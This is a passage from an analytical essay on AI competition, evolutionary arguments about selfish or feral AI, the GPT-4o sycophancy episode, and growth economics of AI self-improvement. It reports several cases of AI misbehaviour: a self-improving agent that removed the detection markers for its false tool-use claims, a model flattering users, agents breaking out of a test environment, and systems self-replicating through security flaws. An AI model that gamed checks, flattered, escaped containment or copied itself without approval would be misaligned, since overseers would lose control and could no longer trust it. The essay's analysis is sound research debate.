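Facts that should become available in the next year or two would help decide between the readings. Suppose a rival releases a much better model in January and Anthropic still isn't satisfied with its safeguards. If it waits and loses customers, that would be strong evidence that its aims influence what it does. If it instead concludes that the safeguards are ready after all, that would support the evolutionary account. The delays would also be more convincing evidence if evaluators could confirm when training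 stopped and started, and if the delays came before accidents as often as after them.

The evolutionary account predicts that companies that hold back will either lose ground to careless ones or become more like them. If Amodei's Race to the Top works, the careless companies should adopt costly practices even when no law requires them. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators slightly supports his view. How much access the accord's other signatories give their auditors will be a better test.

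Amodei has asked for a law that would let regulators block unsafe models and limit how fast companies use AI to build more AI. Such a law would remove Anthropic's reason for not acting alone. If such a bill comes close to passing, it will be worth watching whether the company's lobbyists try to strengthen or weaken it.

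## Are AI systems evolving, or are they being bred?

Competition may shape AI systems as well as the companies that make them. Companies keep some versions of a model and discard others, customers use some models more than others, and engineers base the next models on those that did well. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this process will favour systems that deceive people and take power from them. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that people still decide which AI systems to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to mate.

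### From copying to selfishness

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems differ from one another, for example in their goals and their ability to plan. New systems resemble old ones, because engineers reuse designs and training data even when they train a model from scratch. And some systems spread more than others. AI systems therefore fit the definition of things that undergo natural selection, but that doesn't show they will seek power. Nobody expects that of web browsers, which also fit the definition, as Hendrycks points out. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its successor on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

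The rest of the argument consists of predictions:

1. Companies and armies will hand more decisions to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, because rivals who do so will be faster and cheaper. After months without a mistake, they will stop checking the agents' work.
2. Agents with looser rules will do better. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of one that must never break it, and some more.
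3. Agents that are hard to switch off, or that people depend on, will stay in use longer.
4. AI systems will increasingly develop their own successors, and people will lose their influence over what later generations are like.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information, such as their code, to people's detriment. They need not intend this, just as a cuckoo can lay its eggs in another bird's nest without understanding inheritance.

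The second prediction depends on how well the law is enforced. Suppose an agent that breaks the law makes its owner's business grow 5% a year faster, but the business closes if anyone finds out. Such businesses will gain on honest ones only while the chance of discovery is below about 4.8% a year (1 − 1/1.05), so enough inspection can make honesty the better strategy. Hendrycks accepts that people can change the outcome, and calls for safety research and for cooperation between countries to reduce competition.

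He has some historical evidence for the loss of control. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that an engineer could inspect. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and it is much harder to work out why it makes a particular move. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not foreseen. Each change improved performance and made the systems harder to understand, which suggests that developers will give up transparency for better performance. This history provides little evidence about selfishness, since AlphaZero is no more likely than Deep Blue to stop anyone from switching it off.

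### Who decides which ones reproduce?

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks uses two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad one to show that AI systems undergo selection, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents of the next generation. Dogs in a kennel also meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or don't let them mate, so dogs that are aggressive towards people leave fewer descendants.

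In the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, small random changes accumulate over many generations, and offspring inherit only from their parents. AI development differs on both points. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change, so they can make large changes, and they borrow methods from rival companies' models.

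Borrowing doesn't necessarily make the results safer, however. Bacteria also take genes from unrelated bacteria, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Boudry and Friederich put more weight on who does the selecting than on borrowing.

In one sense of the word, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated in this sense, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been more clearly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI's staff chose to train and release it, not because GPT-4 made altered copies of itself and competed with other models.

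Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Breeders also get traits they never wanted. Poultry breeders had full control over which chickens reproduced, but when they selected for fast growth, they also got many birds that go lame because their bodies outgrow their legs.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply, arguing in an appendix that developers who remove selfish traits may make their products less competitive while others keep selling selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich answer with their airline example and add nuclear power, which also became safer despite commercial competition. They admit that regulators have a harder job with AI. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on known dangers, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody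 has listed.

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is circular, because a system would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide anything. That is a good reply about where selfishness first comes from, but a model might pick up a slight selfish tendency by accident during training, and concealment could help that tendency survive into later versions.

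They also concede that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money, blind selection could make them as selfish as Hendrycks fears, and that this would be a grave danger. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people will keep control of the copying.

### Nearly two million models and their parents

Anyone can download models from the Hugging Face website. Users often fine-tune a model, training it a little further for their own task, and publish the result. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million of the models on the site. They drew family trees by linking each fine-tuned model to the one it came from. They compared related models by metadata, such as licence and language, and by model cards, the descriptions developers publish with them.

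Models from the same family were more alike than models from different families, as one would expect if traits are inherited. But two models with the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because each model would be one set of errors away from its parent and two sets away from its sibling. People who adapt the same model therefore seem to change it in similar ways, either because they want similar things or because they use the same software to prepare and publish it.

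The changes also tended to go in particular directions. Licences moved from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, or towards copyleft terms, which require anyone who shares a modified version to keep it equally open. This is surprising because people who adapt someone else's model usually have no right to loosen its licence. Multilingual models tended to have English-only descendants. Model cards became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

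Probably nobody planned for the site's models to lose languages. A user who needs an English chatbot has no reason to check whether it still works in Portuguese. People may make each change deliberately without intending the overall result.

This drift also doesn't require some models to leave more descendants than others. In Price's equation, a change between parent and offspring belongs to the copying term, not to selection. Suppose 10% of the offspring of multilingual models work only in English, and 2% of the offspring of English-only models are multilingual. The multilingual share will fall towards one sixth even if both kinds have equally many offspring.

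Laufer and colleagues found good evidence of inheritance and directed change. Their data provide much less evidence about whether AI systems are becoming selfish, because a licence label or model card doesn't show how a model behaves when someone tries to replace it.

### Many breeders with different aims

Three scientists doubt the comparison with dogs, partly because so many people are adapting models. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry warn about AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the standard for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting a standard.

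Tierra, a computer simulation from the early 1990s, is a small ecosystem in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Parasites soon appeared. These programs were too short to copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions. Nobody had intended this, but the simulation kept the parasites safely inside one computer.

Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves programs for writing software. It picks a program from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests that version on programming problems.

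The philosopher Boudry replied that the machine is still a breeder because its designers chose the tests (*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Quillette, May 2026; published on his own site as *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*). He is right, but a test can reward the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the machine, reported in 2025 that they had tried to breed programs that would stop falsely claiming to have used a tool. One version got a high score by removing the markers that the developers used to detect such claims.

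In passages Boudry quotes, the three scientists argue that no single breeder is in charge. A company may select its models for docility, but a social media platform may then select those that keep people engaged, and criminals may choose those that get past filters. Each later stage of selection can bring back traits the company removed.

Boudry answers that thousands of people with different tastes also bred dogs, and that this produced many kinds of dog rather than one dangerous kind. He argues that if a platform selects for engagement, the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit, as when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive. He is right that this isn't blind selection. But having many selectors protects people only if they want different things, and many companies share the goal of getting users to enjoy a product and come back.

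### What the thumbs-up selected

OpenAI learned how user approval can go wrong after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users quickly noticed that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

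In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described how this had happened. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

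A small change in how much user ratings count can make a flattering answer beat an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 in user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If user ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.4. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever user ratings count for more than 40%, even though the answers and people's opinions of them stay the same.

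User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Both sides can cite this case. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that when people try to reward an AI system for being right, they reward it for saying what they believe is right, and so may teach it to flatter them. The update turned out as he predicted, and nobody at OpenAI wanted that result. Boudry can answer that OpenAI chose the rewards, noticed the problem and corrected it within days. He also regards flattery as a sign of domestication, because a flattering system is trying too hard to please rather than seeking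 power.

The quick correction is only partly reassuring, because the flattery was so ridiculous that users complained. If a model agreed with people only slightly too often, users might not notice and might rate it above an honest one. The company would then have no reason to withdraw it.

GPT-4o's later history bears on Hendrycks's third prediction, about systems that people depend on. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who were attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. A trait that people liked had kept the model in use, without any attempt by the model to save itself. But OpenAI still controlled the model and retired it from ChatGPT about six months later, in February 2026.

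### Can breeders control something more intelligent?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals fails because AI developers select for a different kind of trait. Farmers have mostly selected for traits that don't affect their control over the animals, as a figure in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* illustrates. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at escaping. AI developers select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving its developers or getting out of their control.

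Boudry replies that people have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, however well it plays. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are more relevant because they could write code and use networks, and those abilities helped them get out of a test environment. The break-in supports the claim that capable agents are harder to contain, but it doesn't show that selection over many generations had given them a wish to escape.

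Boudry condensed his case in a July 2026 PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, arguing that the three scientists had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous form of Darwinian evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

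The arithmetic supports their argument. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks on average, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail dangerously about a hundred times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers will be able to judge AI systems only by their behaviour, but says that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. A breeder who misjudges a dog, however, has one dangerous dog or perhaps a litter, whereas a company that misjudges a model may repeat the same flaw in millions of conversations at once.

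The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that deception gives an AI system power over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive, because they have learned from text by people who sometimes lie. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver, as when a moth whose wings resemble a predator's eyes leaves more offspring. But he says a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

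The GPT-4o update does not fit that argument well. People rated answers from models already in use, and OpenAI used the ratings to train the next version. Answers that pleased people could therefore influence later models, whether or not the answers were true. This is a feedback mechanism, although it favours pleasing answers rather than a desire to survive. Boudry is more convincing when he says that nobody should infer such a desire from deceptive text alone.

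### Copies that nobody approved

Everyone in this debate thinks that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The participants disagree about how close such systems are and how much damage they could do.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite two studies in which AI systems copied themselves. In one, systems did so without explicit instructions. In the other, they broke into computers through security flaws and installed copies there. The three scientists acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Evolution would also require the copies to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread. But a system that can find a computer and install itself has overcome one obstacle to becoming feral.

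Boudry thinks somebody will probably release such a system eventually, by accident or on purpose. He also accepts the scientists' comparison with antibiotics, which kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Attempts to delete feral AI systems could similarly favour those best at avoiding deletion.

Control can prevent this without being perfect, contrary to the stronger claim in the HUN-REN Centre's release. Suppose that in each round, every feral program makes 20 copies, and defenders then delete 99% of the ordinary programs and 90% of a rare, resistant kind. The ordinary programs shrink to a fifth of their number each round, while the resistant ones double. But if each program can make only five copies, the resistant kind halves each round and dies out too, unless an even more resistant kind appears first. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating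 everyone, because they only needed each patient to infect fewer than one other person on average.

Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and obedient AI systems help to hunt feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But this is mainly true of parasites that would die out with the host. A fungus that infects many kinds of amphibian has driven dozens of species to extinction, because it can survive without any particular one of them. Feral AI systems would depend on people for electricity and working computers, at least at first, but they wouldn't need people to be free or prosperous.

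Müller and colleagues believe that governments should act now because the worst outcome would be the collapse of society. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. During the COVID pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of a risk of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

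How disruptive precautions would be depends on what governments restrict. A ban on agents that spread by themselves would affect few people. But the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three scientists want all reproduction of AI systems under central human control. Taken literally, that would end the open sharing of models on sites like Hugging Face, where anyone can copy and adapt them.

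Regulators would also need a way to recognise when breeding is turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction useful but hard to apply without measurable limits. They propose that regulators test the model itself and also assess the whole system around it for signs of a working evolutionary process. The smallpox example suggests measuring how many surviving copies an AI system produces, on average, without anyone's approval. If that number stays below one, an escape will die out by itself.

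## Can growth theory predict how fast AI will develop?

AI research has a threshold like the one that determines whether escaped AI systems spread or die out. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, each improvement will bring the next one sooner. Otherwise, progress will slow unless people keep adding researchers and chips. Economists have studied this kind of feedback for decades, since people also use old ideas to find new ones. But they could study only human researchers, and people disagree about whether their results apply to machines.

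### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how fast AI would develop on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite itself could become far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or even hours, a jump he called "foom". Hanson also thought machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster, but he expected the gains to come from many companies trading with each other and copying each other's ideas.

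Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool, which keeps using its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart proposed a set of self-improving computer tools in 1962, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never came close to taking over an industry. Hanson thought this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He added that a leader's advantage shrinks when information leaks to its rivals.

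In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson also argues from the history of growth. Dozens of new factors have come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall growth rate has made a sudden, lasting jump only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He concludes that another factor is unlikely to cause a jump unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it. He wants that theory to come from the economics of growth, where researchers have spent decades testing their concepts, rather than from concepts invented for the purpose. His three cases are good evidence that such jumps are rare, but weaker evidence about whether AI will cause the next one.

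Yudkowsky answered that economists had fitted their theories to a world in which the minds doing the research stayed the same. Such a theory may predict what a country gains by spending the usual share of its income on research, but not what happens when research becomes cheap. He also complained that a model can fit the data without being constrained by them. If several models fit the past equally well but make different predictions about AI, the fit is no reason to trust any one of them. Hanson replied that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's own theories.

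Hanson and Yudkowsky had much the same argument ten years earlier. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a mailing list message, Hanson asks where Yudkowsky's estimates come from, if not from comparison with other kinds of growth. Yudkowsky answers that he designed the system and is describing how he thinks it will work. This answer is weak because nobody had built the system.

### The arithmetic of self-improvement

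Yudkowsky later described the main question as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment" (*New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). He meant how much better at thinking a machine becomes when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Growth theorists have an equation for this, the idea production function. The economist Charles Jones published a version in 1995 that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. In simple form it is

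ΔS = k · E^λ · S^φ

Here S is the quality of AI software, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. ΔS is the improvement in one period, E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort produces only 41% more improvement, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ determines how past discoveries affect new ones. Romer assumed that new ideas become easier to find in exact proportion to the stock of old ones, which means φ = 1.

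Suppose φ is 0.7 and the number of researchers stays constant. Once the software has doubled, ΔS is 2^0.7, or 1.62, times as large as before. ΔS would have to double to keep the percentage growth rate constant, so that rate falls and the next doubling takes 23% longer.

Now suppose AI does the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. With λ = 0.5, doubling E multiplies ΔS by another 1.41, to 2.30 times its old value. ΔS has more than doubled while S has doubled, so growth speeds up, and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If φ is only 0.3, ΔS rises to 1.74 times its old value, and each doubling takes about 15% more time. In general, if E rises in proportion to S, growth speeds up when λ + φ is greater than 1.

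If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take 5.8 years in the faster case and about 20 years in the slower one. In the faster case, S becomes infinite in less than eight years, which is impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

Yudkowsky's complaint about unconstrained models applies here. When software and effort have both grown at steady rates, the ratio of the two rates equals λ / (1 − φ), but we can't determine λ and φ separately from the data. For example, λ = 0.5 with φ = 0.7 and λ = 1 with φ = 0.4 both give a ratio of 1.67. Both pairs fit the same history, and both imply that AI research would speed up. But with the second pair, each doubling takes 24% less time than the last, and ten doublings take 3.9 years instead of 5.8. We can therefore use steady past growth to work out whether growth would accelerate under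 these assumptions, but not how quickly.

### Chips and the work that AI can't do

Research effort may not keep up with software, because AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. Suppose computing power for experiments is fixed, and doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 41%. In the faster case above, λ then counts for half as much. The sum is 0.25 + 0.7 = 0.95, so each doubling takes about 3.5% longer than the last. If extra AI researchers can do nothing without extra experiments, effort stops growing and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, as it did with a fixed number of human researchers.

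Nobody knows how easily AI labour can replace experiments, and one attempt to measure this was inconclusive. The supply of computing power is growing, with the world's stock of AI chips increasing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Companies with better AI can also earn or raise more money to buy chips.

Tasks that AI can't improve could also stop the acceleration. Suppose half the computing power in training goes to a process that AI can make more efficient, and half to one that it can't. Even if AI eliminates the computing power needed for the first process, the total only halves, so S doubles just once. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the second process too.

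Some better algorithms may also be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. If improvements inherently work this way, many new ideas would achieve little until companies built more data centres. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year, as the theory of directed technical change would suggest. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with fewer chips.

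### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In most industries new ideas have become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is good evidence that φ is below 1, but λ + φ could still be above 1. Research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled about twenty times, so λ / (1 − φ) was about 5.

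In 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson to suppose that the computers of 1970 could already have run a researcher as good as a human. With a ratio of 5, chip progress would have accelerated if research effort had grown as fast as chip density and nothing else had been scarce. But chip companies also need expensive factories, so this prediction is far from safe.

Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which AI software efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. The ratio of these growth rates is 1, so AI research would speed itself up only if effort grew faster than software efficiency. They measure a model's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive for effort to double too.

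The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of 9% per point over the 16 points, but Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

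This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each point brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if the other figures stayed the same. An estimate for small models, 1.5-fold a year, would raise it to about 42%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

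They also suggest using research budgets to estimate how much AI researchers contribute. If a company spends efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers should indicate their contribution. Combined with older estimates of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one, this method implies that AI labour would need to make up at least half of the research budget to reach the 15% threshold.

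That share may be rising quickly. In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the median OpenAI researcher went from using almost no paid AI computing in February 2026 to using about $600 worth a day by late August. At 250 working days a year, that comes to $150,000. This is probably still well under half of what OpenAI spends per researcher, including salaries and experiments, but a few more months of such growth could push it past half.

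These are the developers' own figures, and most of them measure how much researchers use AI rather than how much faster they make discoveries. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but an engineer with an AI assistant can easily write more code than the job needs. Anthropic also compared the decisions AI models and human researchers made on research problems. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comes closer to measuring research ability, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending, and suggest randomised trials to measure how much a more capable model helps.

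Research effort also depends on politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The equation gives some idea of how strict Amodei's proposed limit on using AI to build more AI would need to be. In the faster case above, effort grows by 1% for every 1% improvement in software. A rule that held that growth to 0.5% would lower the sum to 0.95, which would prevent an acceleration without stopping the research.

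### Faster AI in a slow economy

AI research could speed up while the rest of the economy hardly notices. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the tasks people do slowly hold back everything else. They call these tasks weak links. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, total output would be multiplied by

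(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinite productivity there would raise output by less than 1%. If the mental work that people can do at a computer makes up a third of the economy, infinite productivity there would raise output by less than 20%.

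In the full model, machines gradually take over more tasks, and new ideas come from an idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = −2, values based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. Growth can still accelerate with these values because each new idea improves machines by a much larger percentage than it adds to the stock of ideas. Jones and Tonetti try two speeds. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as the computer industry's have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

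The choice between the two speeds matters more than anything the model can determine, and the measurements behind it are sensitive to error. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each year. In their main estimate for American business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

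The draft is preliminary, and its forecasts have varied between versions. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), which summarizes a talk the two economists gave in February, reports that weak links delay explosive growth by 75 years. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, quotes a growth rate of 13% in 2040 for the economists' fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier than the economists assume.

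In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model applies innovation evenly across all tasks. A single stock of ideas improves every machine, whereas real companies have the strongest reason to work on the tasks that hold everything else back. The history of British cotton mills supports his point, since inventors turned to cotton gins when seeds and dirt became the problem. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee a solution. Jones and Tonetti suggest, for example, that helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night may need people for decades.

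Coey also notes that the model can't represent AI improving itself, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. He suggests that AI could raise λ and φ by helping scientists search for ideas and combine them. Yudkowsky made a similar objection in 2008, arguing that the minds doing the research would change. Coey accepts that "it takes a model to beat a model", but he hasn't built an alternative.

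AI could be dangerous even if economic growth stayed slow. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks sooner, because damaging a single link can do great harm. An AI system that excelled only at software might add little to national income, but a criminal could still use it to attack the financial system.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later wrote the Mechanize essay with a third author, reviewed the case for a growth explosion in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They judged an explosion about as likely as not this century if AI could automate nearly all work. They warned against high confidence, partly because the prediction extends the models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

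### How the 2008 predictions have fared

About 15 years after the debate began, the blog post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched it for predictions that could be checked against what had happened since.

| Question | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | Who did better, according to the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
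| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably not | Probably | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes, as designs became standard | No | Hanson |
| Would one project's improvements help other projects? | Yes | Mostly no | Hanson |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had accumulated? | Yes | Much less | Unclear |

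The blogger concludes that Hanson did a little better, and credits his policy of relying on concepts that had already proved useful. The strongest evidence is probably that developers made most of their progress after 2012 with enormous increases in computing power. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. Hanson also expected AI designs to converge, and most developers now use the transformer, so an improvement to it can help all of them.

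Some readers of the post disagreed with its scoring. One objected that language models can exchange what they have learned only by training on each other's output. Another also sided with Yudkowsky on sharing, because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. That reader credited Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner and in more general forms, and Hanson with expecting huge investments and large projects that sell their products to the public.

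Yudkowsky thinks events have gone further in his direction than he had argued, because systems with simple designs, such as GPT-3, turned out to be useful across many subjects. The blogger searched the debate for a clear prediction of this and couldn't find one. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge about Go after only days of playing against itself. But language models, which are much more general, learn from vast amounts of human writing. Yudkowsky also admits that AI became much more capable without rewriting itself, which he had not expected.

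Later figures make algorithms look more important than the blog post suggests. Between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model as good as GPT-2. That is about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power developers use for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly two fifths of their combined growth. Hanson was right that computing power would matter a great deal, but it was reasonable for Yudkowsky to emphasise algorithms.

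No company has suddenly pulled away from the rest. The 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 took more than a year, and the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic came closest to Hanson's UberTool when it held back Mythos in early 2026, but by Amodei's account its lead shrank. This supports Hanson's view, though it is only one case, and the feedback was probably still too weak then to produce the acceleration Yudkowsky predicted.

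## What does economic theory miss when the technology can do the work and make the choices?

Yudkowsky complained that growth economists had studied a world in which only people did research. In both families of economic theory, people also do the work and earn wages for it, choose what to buy, and are better off when they can buy more. An economist who studies bakeries can take all this for granted, because a dough mixer doesn't choose its replacement or spend the bakery's profits.

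Suppose AI takes over a bakery one role at a time. First it runs the ovens and keeps the accounts, and the bakers leave. Both families of theory can describe this as capital replacing labour. Next, the owner lets an AI system choose the equipment and suppliers. Nelson and Winter's model still works, because its firms need only a rule for when to search and what to adopt. But the theory of research as an investment explains a firm's choices by what the people in charge want and believe, so an economist using it would now have to know what the AI system is trying to achieve.

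Finally, suppose AI systems own the bakery and spend its income on computing power. Alchian's argument still applies, because profitable firms survive no matter who runs them. But the customers may be other AI systems, so an economist can no longer infer from a firm's growth that people are getting something they want.

### Four complaints about economics training

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that economics courses make people worse at imagining a future with AI that could do what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company, doing research and learning new skills. He stressed that no such AI existed yet.

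Byrnes first objects to the words "labour" and "capital". Labour means people, and capital means things such as machines and buildings, but the words also carry assumptions. Economists assume that a firm can own machines and buy as many as it likes, while workers can look for better jobs and can't be owned or copied. Byrnes thinks the AI he imagines would resemble labour in most respects. An economist who calls it capital may picture something like an injection-moulding machine, and so not consider that it could take over the world. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay on the same problem, adds that AI systems might multiply like capital but learn and invent like people. It also points out that slavery blurred the distinction between labour and capital long ago.

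A reader called jmh replied that Byrnes should look at human capital, the economists' term for the skills that make a worker productive. That helps only a little, since a worker can't sell her skills and no longer have them. The economics professor Jakub Growiec agrees with Byrnes and proposes dividing production into physical work and information processing, regardless of whether a person or a machine does it. His proposal suggests that the problem is a habit among economists rather than economic theory itself, because they can write the same kinds of equation with different inputs.

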